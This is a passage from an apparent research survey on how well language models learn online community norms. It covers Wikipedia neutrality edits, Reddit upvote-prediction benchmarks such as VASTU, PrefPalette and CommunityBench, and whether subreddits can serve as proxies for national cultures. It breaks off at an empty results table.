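*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had several language models rate the bias of articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. All of the models found more bias in Grokipedia, but some were considerably stricter than others. The study measured agreement between models, so it doesn't show which of them, if any, came close to the standard of Wikipedia's editors.

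### Whose judgment should count

On r/ChangeMyView, moderators and members disagreed about the rules of their own community. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared Wikipedia editors with outsiders, who may have had a different idea of neutrality.

Outsiders can be right about what a policy requires. One text in the study said that a clinic offering herbal medicine and acupuncture "can treat" many conditions. An editor changed this to "treats", while GPT-4 wrote "provides services" in one version and "claims to treat" in another. Ashkinaze and colleagues think GPT-4 may have applied the policy more faithfully than the editor, because "treats" suggests more strongly than "can treat" that herbal medicine works.

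The editor could reply that a clinic "treats" a condition whenever it offers treatment, successful or not, whereas "can treat" implies success. Under the policy, editors should also be careful with the word "claim", because it can suggest that somebody is not credible. GPT-4's prompt included a warning against such wording. "Provides services" avoids both problems, though it is vague. Knowing the policy's details helps in judging this case but does not show that the editor's wording was the best available.

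There is a good case for taking readers' judgment as the standard. Editors write the encyclopedia for readers, and if most readers find a sentence slanted, its tone probably isn't neutral. Editors may also become so used to certain phrases that they no longer notice how they sound. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors cannot override its principles by consensus, so an outsider who can point to the policy's text has a legitimate argument against them.

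That case is much weaker for due weight. The policy explicitly rejects giving a fringe theory as much space as the scientific consensus, though a reader may think equal space is fairer. Even on tone, a word can seem biased in isolation and still be right. Johnson and colleagues give the example of "dictator", which may be a slur in one article and accurately reflect reliable sources in another. Editors can use the article, its sources and earlier discussions to decide.

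Experienced editors' judgment should be the standard for whether a model has learned Wikipedia's norm, because a norm consists of what members expect of one another. But one editor's change is a poor measure of that judgment. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a panel of editors would be better, and ideally its members would see the whole article. Readers' preferences are still useful evidence of whether a rewrite sounds neutral to its audience.

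### What editors notice in model-written text

For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 people who had used language models to edit the site. Several said that the models' writing was too positive or promotional, with phrases such as "it's one of the best". Experienced editors toned this down, checked the facts against sources and often rewrote the text heavily before publishing it. One received praise for improving another editor's section, although ChatGPT had done the work.

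Newer editors found this much harder. One read ChatGPT's text several times but couldn't tell what to remove until another editor pointed it out. An editor with two decades of experience said he knew in his "gut" what belonged in Wikipedia. Both could read the policy, so the difference presumably came from practice and other editors' corrections.

The interviews don't measure how often models violate the policy, and Zhou and colleagues interviewed only people who had chosen to use models. The interviews also show that editors react to more than neutrality. One participant had seen people severely criticise an article because a model had written it, and he thought editors sometimes attacked good edits for that reason. A dataset that treated every rejected edit as biased would count objections to the use of a model as objections to the content.

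In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The stated reason, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, is that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". The vote was 40 to 2, according to ARY News' *Wikipedia bans editors from using AI to generate article content* (2026). Editors may still use models for translation and for basic corrections to their own writing, but the guideline warns that a model can go beyond what they asked for and change the meaning. GPT-4 did something like this when it changed "especially" to "possibly".

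The vote is evidence that experienced editors often find model-written text unacceptable, but it doesn't show how much of their objection is about neutrality, since they also object to invented facts and the work of checking. The guideline also sets a separate norm for how people may write articles. An editor who used GPT-4 today to rewrite someone else's sentence about Java would break it, even if every other editor considered the result neutral.

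## VASTU: predicting what a community approves of

A newcomer to r/AskHistorians could learn every reason moderators remove comments and still not know how to write a comment that members welcome. Removals are evidence only of what a community disapproves of, which is half of its injunctive norms, and they don't distinguish between the comments that stay up. Researchers mostly use votes as evidence of what the community approves of.

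Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, studied upvotes because any user can give one and they work the same way in every subreddit. They sampled 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, taking 100 per subreddit from 2016 and 100 from 2022. They gave GPT-4o each comment, the one it replied to and a description of the subreddit, and asked for up to three keywords to explain the upvotes. Grouping similar keywords produced 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Only humour and being "relatable" appeared in at least three quarters of the subreddits in both years. GPT-4o gave humour as a reason for 51% of the 2016 comments and 34% of the 2022 ones.

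Existing measures of prosocial language, such as politeness and supportiveness, explained much less. They picked up at least a quarter of the relevant comments for only 14 of the 64 values in 2016 and 10 of the 72 in 2022.

Two annotators checked a sample and found that 77% of the keywords described something present in the comment, but members may have upvoted the comments for other reasons. GPT-4o also received only popular comments, so it would have listed humour as a value even if unpopular comments were just as funny. Finding out what members approve of requires comparing popular comments with unpopular ones.

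### From votes to labels

*VASTU* makes this comparison with 75,000 comments, 5,000 from each of 15 subreddits. Three subreddits cover each of five topics: gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. They include r/2007scape (about an online game), r/AskHistorians, r/personalfinance and r/socialism.

The researchers labelled a comment "high" if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was above the 95th percentile for its subreddit and "low" if it was below the 70th. They left out the quarter of comments in between and took equal numbers of high and low comments. They also left out comments that moderators had removed. A model therefore has to find the most popular comments among those that moderators allowed.

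The word "low" is a little misleading because it covers seven comments in ten (an appendix describes it as the bottom 30%, which doesn't match the 70th percentile). Many of these are probably ordinary comments that few people voted on. A comment that nobody noticed gets the same label as one that members downvoted heavily, so the label can't be used to tell indifference from disapproval.

### How well models did

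The main measure is AUROC (also called AUC in earlier experiments). Here it is the chance that a model ranks a high comment above a low one.

| Model | Trained on VASTU's votes? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detector, with its scores reversed | No | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | No | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | No | 0.58 |
| DialogRPT, an older model trained on votes from across Reddit | No | 0.59 |
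| GPT-4o, with the subreddit's description and the preceding comment | No | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, comment only | Yes | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B, with the description and the preceding comment | Yes | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, all subreddits together | Yes | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, a separate model for each subreddit | Yes | 0.74 |

The two small language models the researchers fine-tuned scored between 0.64 and 0.71, depending on how much context they had. ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, did best. Even logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, scored 0.69 when trained separately on each subreddit, higher than any prompted model.

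The reversed toxicity detector's score of 0.45 means that when a high comment was paired with a low one, the high comment was slightly more likely to be the more toxic of the two. The score varied by about 0.05 between subreddits, so the relationship is weak and may not hold in all of them. The score also excludes comments that moderators had removed, which probably included many of the most toxic. Still, promoting the least toxic comments in these subreddits would be no better than choosing at random for finding what members like.

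With plain prompts, language models missed over 80% of the high comments. The researchers suspect that safety training has taught the models to confuse desirable comments with sanitised ones. They examined 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that the model undervalued short jokes, harmless swearing and, in the gaming subreddits, references that only players would understand. It also overvalued comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or too simple for an expert community.

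The wording of the prompt probably contributed too. It asked whether a comment would be in the top 5% by upvotes, but half of the test comments were. Suppose a certain kind of joke is three times as common among top comments as among the rest. In the test, three quarters of such jokes have the label "high". In the subreddit itself, the chance that one of them is in the top 5% is

(3 × 5) / (3 × 5 + 95) = 0.14

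or about 14%. A model that understood the community perfectly well could answer "low" every time, and the test would mark it wrong in three cases out of four. This explains why models said "low" so often, though not why they were especially hard on jokes and swearing.

Another problem makes the prompted models look worse than they may be. They answered only "high" or "low", whereas ModernBERT gave each comment a probability. If the researchers calculated AUROC from the bare answers, it was simply

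AUROC = (share of high comments recognised + share of low comments recognised) / 2

which gives no credit for ranking comments within each group. If ModernBERT's probabilities for high and low comments followed two bell curves of equal width, its 0.74 would shrink to about 0.68 if it too had to give one-word answers. That would account for about half of its lead over GPT-4o's best score.

Asking the models to reason first did not improve their ranking. GPT-4o's AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.56 with step-by-step reasoning. The three prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, and two are small versions, so a current model might do better. But the large improvement from training on votes suggests that some of what members like is hard to work out from general knowledge.

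### How local approval is

The researchers conclude that what members value depends on the community, and that platforms should train a separate small model for each community instead of one model for all. Their best result only weakly supports this. ModernBERT scored 0.73 when trained on all 15 subreddits together and averaged 0.74 when trained on each alone. For BERT, the scores were 0.70 and 0.71. Only logistic regression gained much from separate training, rising from 0.65 to 0.69.

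So most of what ModernBERT learned seems to apply in many subreddits. Recognising the subreddit alone could not have helped the pooled model, because half of each subreddit's comments were labelled high. The pooled ModernBERT did far better than DialogRPT, although both use one model for every subreddit, so DialogRPT's low score doesn't show that shared patterns are useless.

The one-point difference probably understates local variation, for two reasons. First, each separate model had about 4,000 training comments, while the pooled model had about 60,000, so local examples must have helped more than examples from elsewhere. Second, the pooled model could often infer the subreddit from a comment's vocabulary, since people discuss mortgages in r/personalfinance and not in r/2007scape, so it could have learned some local standards too. The researchers don't report results for a model trained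 on 14 subreddits and tested on the fifteenth, or trained on r/AskHistorians and tested on r/2007scape, either of which would be a better test.

Adding the subreddit's name and description raised Gemma's score only from 0.65 to 0.66, and adding the preceding comment then raised it to 0.71. In the NormVio experiments, by contrast, the subreddit's name was the most useful context. That may be because the NormVio models had to predict which rule a moderator would cite, and communities have different rules. Whether a reply is funny or helpful depends more on what it is replying to.

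The clearest evidence that communities approve of different things comes from an analysis of an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees. The researchers used SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs, to find what pushed a comment towards "high" or "low". Prosocial language was the strongest signal of a high comment in advice subreddits (+0.121), but it pushed predictions slightly towards "low" in gaming (−0.056), science (−0.048) and politics (−0.029). Words such as "I" and "me" pushed predictions towards "high" in advice but towards "low" in science. A comment like "I went through this last year, and it does get easier" might therefore do well in r/personalfinance and badly in r/science.

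These differences make sense, but they mattered little for prediction. XGBoost scored 0.67 with a separate model for each subreddit and 0.66 with one model for all of them. Approval is partly local, but VASTU doesn't show that a single model would work badly for these communities.

### What else a score measures

Suppose two people make the same joke under the same post, one after five minutes and the other after five hours. The first joke might get 400 points and the second only 2, because hardly anyone scrolls down far enough to see the second. VASTU would label the first joke high and the second low, and no model given only the text could get both right.

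*ValueScope* (Chan Young Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures how much timing matters. For 13 subreddits, the researchers trained models to predict which of two comments had the higher score. The models were right 61.7% of the time when given only the comments, 66.1% when also given the post titles, and 73.9% when the time of posting was added. Adding the author made no difference on average. The time of posting improved the predictions more than the post's title did, although it has nothing to do with what members value.

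VASTU acknowledges that timing, visibility and a tendency to follow earlier votes all affect a comment's score, and its models had no information about when a comment appeared. Some of their errors were therefore probably unavoidable, and 0.74 may be closer to the best possible result than it looks. Models also did better when votes gave a clearer signal. ModernBERT's AUROC rose to 0.79 when "high" meant the top 1% and fell to 0.70 when it meant the top 10%.

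Jokes raise a different difficulty, because people may upvote them even where the rules forbid them. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that moderators in the group of subreddits containing r/science and r/AskHistorians remove jokes. VASTU doesn't include removed comments, however popular they were, so its votes can't show how often members and moderators disagree. ValueScope reports contradictory results for r/askscience, which also bans jokes. Its main text says that the subreddit prefers serious comments, but an appendix says that it likes humorous ones much more than two similar subreddits do. The appendix suggests that a joke that survives r/askscience's strict moderation is usually also a good answer. If so, a model that learned from votes alone that r/askscience likes jokes would give newcomers bad advice.

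### Varying one thing at a time

Park and colleagues wanted to know whether members reward a quality such as politeness separately from a comment's timing and subject. They used the return potential model, which the social scientist Jay Jackson introduced in 1966. It plots how much a group approves of a behaviour against how much of it a person shows. The highest point of the curve is the group's ideal. In a science forum, for example, approval might rise as comments become more supportive and then level off.

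They studied six dimensions: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites a real comment at several levels of one dimension, keeping its meaning. "ty!" might become the more formal "thank you".
2. A classifier trained on GPT-4's comparisons measures how far the rewrite moved along that dimension, for example from 0.2 to 0.4 on formality.
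3. A model trained on the subreddit's votes predicts a score for each version, with the same post and time of posting. If the prediction rises from 2 to 5, the extra 3 points count as the effect of the greater formality.

The post and time are the same for both versions, so they can't explain the difference. But nobody voted on the rewrites, so every effect is estimated from a model's predictions. The part of that model that processes the comment is the least reliable, since the comment alone gave only 61.7% accuracy. Expert annotators also thought only 71% of the rewrites could have appeared in the subreddit, compared with 91% of the originals.

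Some results are still plausible. Supportive comments earned more approval in r/askscience than in its parody, r/shittyaskscience. Approval varied with sarcasm and humour in similar ways in r/democrats and r/republican, so two groups with opposed opinions may have similar tastes in tone. Real comments by people who used both subreddits in a pair also support this contrast between the science and political pairs. On average, people were much ruder, more sarcastic and more humorous in the parody than in r/askscience, but changed very little between r/republican and r/democrats.

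### Adding basic values

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 45 subreddits and to deeper motives than tone. It used nine dimensions of style and psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. Schwartz developed these values to compare people across countries, but using them on Reddit does not by itself connect subreddits to national cultures.

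Li and colleagues had a large language model write versions of comments that differed in one attribute, and trained a small model to recognise each attribute. Another model learned how much weight to give each attribute when predicting which of two comments had the higher score. The table shows its accuracy with different sets of attributes.

| Information about attributes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
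| Nine dimensions of style | 84.5% |
| Ten Schwartz values | 84.4% |
| All 19 | 84.9% |

Schwartz's values alone improved accuracy by 0.7 points, and adding them to the dimensions of style improved it by 0.4. The 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o that the paper emphasises is relative (84.9% against 57.9%), and the model had nearly all of that lead without any attributes. The values therefore add very little to what the model learned about votes from the comments, posts and times.

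The weights may still help to describe a community. In r/RoastMe, directness and sarcasm had the most weight, and achievement and security the least, which fits the subreddit's purpose. Some weights are harder to interpret. In r/2meirl4meirl, which is known for bleak, self-deprecating jokes, tradition and humour had the most weight.

Li and colleagues checked some of the weights for r/AskHistorians. The model gave high weight to stimulation, Schwartz's term for novelty and excitement, and low weight to security and power. Annotators compared 100 pairs of comments for each value, and their ratings correlated with votes at 0.10 for stimulation, −0.04 for security and −0.06 for power. The order is as predicted, but the margin of error is about 0.2, so chance could easily explain the differences.

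PrefPalette also provides evidence about how quickly such models go out of date. Its model, trained on 2022 data, was 84.9% accurate on other posts from that year but only 69.3% accurate on comments from January 2023. Communities can't have changed their norms that much in a month, so the model had probably learned a lot about the news and running jokes of 2022. The researchers also collected their data in January 2023, so people may still have been voting on some of that month's comments.

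VASTU has no similar test. All of its comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and its researchers did not separate training and test comments by date. A model that scores 0.74 on this data might do much worse on comments from 2026. The broadest preferences seem to last longer, since Goyal and colleagues found that humour and relatability were widespread in both 2016 and 2022. But a newcomer to r/socialism would still need to learn which jokes its members like now.

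### Small communities

Models trained on votes need a lot of them, and most subreddits are small. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 language models on 6,919 communities, many more than the other studies. In one task, a model reads a community profile that GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments there. The model then picks the reply that members liked best from about four options. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Predicting how approval was divided among the replies was harder. The best model scored 0.17 on a scale where 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the members' ranking and 1 means the two matched perfectly.

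GPT-4o did much better, at 84%, when it had to identify a community from a discussion and the members' preferences. But it did nearly as well without the preferences, probably because it recognised the community by its subject, so the score doesn't show that it can predict what members like.

Accuracy was markedly lower in communities with few subscribers. Lin and Wei attribute this to the smaller amount of data on those communities. Noisy labels from small numbers of votes are another likely cause. Suppose 60% of members would upvote one reply and 50% would upvote another. If ten people vote on each, the less popular reply gets more upvotes about a quarter of the time. With a thousand voters on each, this almost never happens. Even a model that perfectly predicted which reply a small community's members preferred would be scored as wrong whenever the less popular reply happened to get more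 upvotes.

Reddit's scores also don't show how divided a community is. As Lin and Wei point out, a score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. They estimate the split for each comment partly from the share of upvotes on the post above it, but members may agree about a post and argue over the replies. In a subreddit with a few hundred members, asking a dozen regulars which of four replies they prefer, and why, would probably reveal more about its norms than the votes do.

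## What is lost between online communities and national or ethnic cultures

When AI researchers test whether a model understands a culture, they usually mean the culture of a country or of the people who speak a language. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) surveyed 90 papers and found that 37 used a region as a proxy for culture, 35 used a language and 17 used both. (The 17 are probably included in both of the other counts, which would mean that 55 papers used at least one.) None of the papers explicitly defined culture. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan et al., 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers and found that cultural datasets still rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science.

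Adilazuarda and colleagues consider proxies sensible because nobody can measure culture directly, but they want researchers to state which part of culture each proxy captures. They also borrow anthropology's distinction between thin descriptions, which report from outside what a group does or believes, and thick descriptions, which include members' own explanations. By that standard, a removed comment is thin evidence of a subreddit's norms, and a moderator's public explanation of the removal makes the evidence slightly thicker.

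### Objections to national proxies

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews 57 papers, 36% of which use nationality as a proxy for culture. In their limitations sections, 40% acknowledge that their proxies cover only a few cultures, 28% that they miss variation within a group, and 12% that they treat culture as unchanging.

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman also object to collecting "cultural facts" from the web. Suppose a dataset contains the statement that people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop". Somebody wrote that because it had become a familiar thing to say about Midwesterners, so the dataset records a stereotype, accurate or not. They are right that this method favours habits people find worth mentioning over those they practise without remark, but their conclusion that it can only learn stereotypes seems too strong, because members sometimes describe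 their own customs accurately. They suggest studying exchanges in which people enforce or dispute a norm, for example in Reddit's comment threads and votes.

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) criticises 20 benchmarks that test cultural understanding. One puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Others use a few annotators to represent a whole culture, or take the majority's answer as correct and discard disagreement as noise. An anthropologist would see that disagreement as part of the culture. The paper would keep the nation as one layer of culture, alongside local, diasporic and other ties.

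One critique of cultural benchmarks found that only six of those it reviewed treat nations as cultures, but nearly all have a bias that comes from online platforms. Many draw on Reddit, X or Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, male, urban and used to digital technology. Replacing countries with subreddits would therefore address the objection to treating nations as cultures but make the platform bias worse.

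In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) proposes that researchers study "communicative ecologies", meaning the institutions, writing systems, subject areas, media and communities through which people use a language. For example, they might test a model on how patients speak to doctors in a particular city, rather than on "Arabic" in general. A subreddit fits this proposal well as one setting among many, but nothing in the proposal supports treating it as a substitute for a country.

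### The case for generalising from subreddits

Countries are internally varied too, which is relevant to whether subreddits are too arbitrary to count as cultures. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for the Re3Culture dataset. They checked each person's ties to the culture, including nationality, ethnicity, language and family background, and sampled people of different ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. On Schwartz's ten basic values, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures.

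Averages for small groups are noisy, which probably inflates the first figure. But small random samples resembled the full community more closely than demographic groups did, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation. In these four countries, knowing a person's nationality gives only limited information about their values.

Subreddits also have clearer boundaries than ethnic groups and better records of sanctions, so researchers can check their methods there first. For example, Park and colleagues found that most violations of widely enforced norms on Reddit stayed up, which suggests that a researcher in a village could be wrong to assume that people accept any behaviour they do not rebuke. If a method fails when researchers can check it against rules, logs and surveys, they have little reason to trust it where these are missing.

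This is a good argument for applying lessons about method from subreddits to national and ethnic cultures. A model's score may not carry over, though, because these cultures differ from subreddits in ways that affect what a model has to learn.

### Joining, leaving and punishment

People choose their subreddits, but they grow up in a nation or an ethnic group. Most members of r/socialism were probably socialists before they joined. If their comments resemble one another, they may have learned the community's norms or arrived with similar habits, and researchers can't tell which from how well a model predicts the comments. Children learn how to greet an elder from people who correct them repeatedly, long before they could explain the custom. Subreddits provide little evidence about how people learn such norms.

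Some people, such as migrants, learn a national culture as adults, and newcomers to Reddit also adapt. In *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which newcomers tended to match the toxicity of each subreddit they joined. Using their own model, they find that long-time members use more of a community's typical language than newcomers do. Long-time members may have learned this language, but it could also be that newcomers who didn't fit in soon left.

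People can easily leave a subreddit, which can make its members look more united than they were. Suppose 300 of 1,000 members reject a rule. If half of them leave and everybody else stays, the share who reject it falls from 30% to about 18%, although nobody has changed their mind. In a country, people who reject a custom mostly stay, and many keep following it because their family or neighbours would punish them otherwise. Bicchieri's account allows for norms that most people privately dislike, and such norms probably last longer where leaving is hard. A norm learner developed on subreddits could therefore wrongly infer that people in a national culture agree with the norms they follow.

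The difference in how easily people can leave is one of degree. Members of r/ChangeMyView disagreed with their moderators and stayed, and someone who depends on a support forum may find it painful to leave. But people who break with their family's customs can lose their family, which is a greater loss than being banned from a forum.

Enforcement differs too. A moderator's removal has a date, a target and a definite outcome, but most customs have no official enforcer. A guest who arrives an hour late may get a slightly cooler welcome and no second invitation. A model can learn the custom from this only if it recognises the coolness as a sanction.

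Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman cite an exchange from Mendoza-Denton's research between two Latina high-school students from rival gangs. When one girl asked in Spanish what the other was looking at, the second told her not to speak Spanish to her because she didn't speak it well enough. The rebuke enforced a standard for who could claim to be Mexican, but an observer would also have to know about the girls' posture, make-up and friends to recognise this, and someone who simply labelled the transcript "rude" would miss it.

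Nations also have official enforcers, such as courts, schools and employers, and subreddit users also express disapproval informally, through downvotes and hostile replies. Removals are therefore probably a better model of how a school enforces its rules than of how people enforce table manners. Testing a learner only on removals covers only the kind of sanction that is easiest to recognise.

### Unwritten norms and life outside text

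The contrast between written rules on Reddit and tacit norms in nations is smaller than it looks. Many subreddits have no written rules, and some communities keep rules mainly to look legitimate. And nations have laws, religious teachings, etiquette guides and advice for travellers.

Unlike nations, many subreddits have a short list of rules published by the people who enforce them. A researcher can put this list in a prompt and compare the model's answer with the rule a moderator cited. For a national custom, the researcher must first write the norm down, and any mistake in the wording becomes part of the test. The model also has to work out whether a norm exists and whom it covers before applying it.

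Another difference is that subreddit rules govern one kind of behaviour, posting messages. Yao and colleagues asked participants to choose situations that revealed their culture's values. Family, education, work and personal life choices were among the most popular topics in all four countries. Religion, and arts and traditions, were less popular, although participants in Singapore chose religion more often than participants elsewhere did. The researchers selected the candidate situations partly because people might discuss them with an AI system, so the list may have included too little about ritual.

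People often discuss families and jobs on Reddit, but a rule such as "Be civil" governs how they discuss caring for a parent, not whether they should provide that care. A model could learn every rule in r/personalfinance without learning which relative is expected to pay for a grandmother's medical treatment.

Some online discussions judge how people behave at home and at work. Social Chemistry 101, a benchmark of everyday norms, draws on Reddit, but AlKhamissi and colleagues object that it inherits the biases of Reddit's communities. They also cite the anthropologist Miller, who warns against treating online posts as direct records of offline life. Someone describing a family quarrel to strangers may defend a principle they would never mention to their family.

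Studies of Reddit tend to leave out the communities most like families and villages. *How Conversational Structure and Style Shape Online Community Experiences* (2025) points out that groups based on bonds between particular people may naturally stay small. Researchers who choose subreddits by size and activity will therefore find few of them.

### One platform, mostly in English

All subreddits have the same voting system and sitewide policy, and most of the datasets are in English, so subreddits may share many norms even where their rules differ. A model could distinguish the standards of r/askscience from those of its parody and still classify publicly contradicting a stranger as acceptable, whatever the two people's ages. Users of both subreddits probably accept this, so a test that compares the two would not show whether the model can recognize cultures where it is unacceptable.

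Subreddits are easy to compare because they share a platform, but researchers can't use them to estimate how much more norms would vary if the platform, the language and the users' upbringing all changed. Ye and colleagues' moderation data in four languages are a partial exception, but they all come from Reddit.

### Overlapping membership

Someone who posts in one subreddit may belong to dozens of others. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues treat a member's language as a mixture of the subreddit's own language and that of other subreddits where the person has recently posted. The probability that the person's next word is *w* is

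*P*(*w*) = *g*₀ψ(*w*) + Σₛ *g*ₛθₛ(*w*)

where ψ(*w*) is how often the word occurs in the subreddit's own language, θₛ(*w*) is how often it occurs in another subreddit *s*, and the weights *g* add up to 1. If *g*₀ is 1, members conform completely when they post. If it is 0, they only bring in language from elsewhere.

In a test on 112 growing subreddits with about 84,000 users, the mixture model predicted new comments slightly better than assuming full conformity, and both did much better than assuming none. So members adapt to the subreddit and bring a little from elsewhere. But vocabulary is only a rough proxy for norms. People in a basketball forum use basketball terms because of the topic, and the model counts this as conformity.

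*Among Us* (Corso, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture of adaptation and persistent habits. Its models recognised users of conspiracy forums in ordinary subreddits with an average accuracy of 87%, but models trained for a particular subreddit did up to 17 percentage points better than general ones, which suggests that the signs differed between subreddits. How much of their habits people carry between communities evidently depends on the communities, since Jung and colleagues' models could not identify, from their writing, people who used both r/RoastMe and r/ToastMe.

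As Adilazuarda and colleagues note, every person belongs to several cultures at once, defined by such things as profession, religion, region and class, and different situations bring out different ones. This is true of members of both subreddits and nations, but on Reddit the subreddit's name shows whose rules apply. At a wedding between families of different faiths in Singapore, a guest has to work out which customs matter at each moment, and a model would have to do the same. Experiments that supply the community's name remove the need to work this out.

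### Does failure on subreddits predict failure on national norms?

GPT-5.2 named the right rule for only 43% of the violations in PluRule, although it had each community's rules in front of it. It is tempting to conclude that the model must do even worse on national norms, which nobody can paste into a prompt. The argument has three steps:

1. The model often misapplies norms that it has in writing.
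2. A norm is harder to apply without the written version.
3. Therefore, the model will misapply unwritten national norms even more often.

The second step is true only if the model knows equally little about both norms from its training, which is often not the case. Its training data probably contain guidebooks, novels and thousands of travellers' stories that mention taking off one's shoes in a Japanese home, but may contain almost nothing about how the moderators of r/santamonica interpret Rule 6. The model could easily know the Japanese custom without any written rule and still misread the forum's rule. Similarly, a Londoner may queue correctly without ever having read a rule about it, then misapply a chess club's printed rules on a first visit.

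The argument therefore also needs the premise that training has taught the model no more about national norms than about those of a small forum. Bagheri Nezhad reviewed over 50 papers and concluded that the amount of training data remains one of the strongest predictors of how well a model handles a language. More data does not guarantee that the model understands the culture, since results also depend on the language of the prompt and on who wrote the test. But the difference in data between national cultures and small forums is large enough that the premise can't be taken for granted.

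The premise is more plausible for an ethnic group that passes on its customs mostly by word of mouth, and for the tacit parts of a well-known culture. If Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman are right about what people mention, a model may have learned the norm about shoes but not how a host signals that a guest has stayed too long. The argument from failure is therefore stronger for norms that people have written less about.

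Good documentation may not be enough either. GPT-4 often misjudged which sentences broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy, one of the best-documented norms of any online community. The test had problems, so this is weak evidence against the idea that a model will apply a norm well just because it has seen a great deal about it.

The reason a model fails also matters. If it misses a repost because it wasn't shown the earlier post, the failure isn't evidence of how it would handle a national custom. If it treats a report of an insult as an insult, as GPT-4 did with the advertisement about Barack Obama, it is misusing information it has and could make the same mistake in any culture. PluRule's overall score combines many kinds of errors, so that score alone can't support a prediction about national norms.

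A better test would give the same model matched questions about subreddits and countries, with and without a written statement of the relevant norm. If the statement helped much more with subreddits, the model probably already knew much about the national norms.

### Does success on subreddits predict success on national norms?

A model that has learned the norms of hundreds of subreddits may not be able to learn those of a country, because the most successful models learned from large numbers of local decisions. ModernBERT's best result on VASTU came from training on thousands of labelled comments from each subreddit. No country keeps a comparable record of approved and disapproved behaviour. Researchers would have to decide whose judgments count, then ask those people to label examples.

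The argument also assumes that a new culture differs from the training communities in the same ways that those communities differ from one another. This is reasonable for another Lemmy community, which may have nearly the same rules as one in the training data, but much less reasonable for a family dinner in Seoul. Bagheri Nezhad cites a comparable finding that a model's ability in several languages did not reliably predict how well it matched different cultures' values.

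A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. One participant from Singapore and one from China told Yao and colleagues that media companies should be responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared mainly about accuracy, while the one from China cared mainly about social harm and public order. A model that had learned only their answers might wrongly predict that they would also agree about an accurate report that could cause panic. Most records of removals and votes also leave out the reasons behind them.

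The NormVio models became more accurate when they received a subreddit's name, so a single model can, to some extent, apply different standards in different communities. A model that adapts to national cultures would need that ability too.

### Studies that connect subreddits with larger cultures

One way to connect online communities with national or ethnic cultures is to measure the same values in both. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, measured Schwartz's ten values in 11,616 subreddits. They used English posts and comments from January to August 2022 that had at least ten words and ten upvotes. One classifier estimated which values a text concerned, and a second estimated whether the text was for or against them. The second is needed to tell apart subreddits such as r/religion and r/atheism, which are both among those most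 concerned with tradition. The researchers then averaged the results for each subreddit.

The classifiers were trained mainly on other kinds of text, so the researchers tested them on text from Reddit. Annotators ranked texts by their relevance to a value. Their rankings correlated with one another at 0.63 on average, and the first classifier's rankings correlated with the annotators' average at 0.51. The second classifier had an F1 score of 0.72. The classifiers are accurate enough to find broad patterns across many posts, but not to judge individual posts.

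Many of the patterns make sense. For instance, members of r/AbolishTheMonarchy strongly opposed conformity. More importantly for comparisons with larger cultures, support for tradition in subreddits about particular places was associated with conservative US states, which suggests that these subreddits reflect some real regional differences. But American states share a language and a government, so the result doesn't show that the method would work across countries. Borenstein and colleagues also cite a study that used word lists to measure values in Twitter posts with known locations and found no correlation with surveys. They say they study online communities, not the cultural backgrounds of their members.

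Even an accurate measure of Schwartz's values would be a poor guide to specific norms. In Re3Culture, participants completed a standard questionnaire on the ten values and later ranked the values that mattered in particular situations. Their questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues used a language model to match participants' own terms to Schwartz's values, which may have introduced errors and lowered the score. But people's priorities also changed with the topic. On average, conformity outweighed independence in questions about law and justice, but independence far outweighed conformity in questions about personal life choices. PrefPalette's use of Schwartz's values on Reddit therefore links it only weakly to national cultures.

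*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) compared general profiles with specific reactions more directly. Its benchmark, CARE, contains 9,947 popular comments from 207 subreddits on 2,166 news articles about Covid-19 in 2020. The researchers assigned each subreddit a topic and a location, ranging in scale from the whole world to Los Angeles. The subreddits cover four continents.

Two of Google's Gemini models were asked to write a comment that a member might have posted about each article. The table shows how often the simulated comment matched the community's attitude (positive, negative or neutral) and how often it matched the tone of at least one real comment, counting close synonyms as the same tone.

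| Information given to the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attitude | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tone | Gemini 3.1 Pro: attitude | Gemini 3.1 Pro: tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
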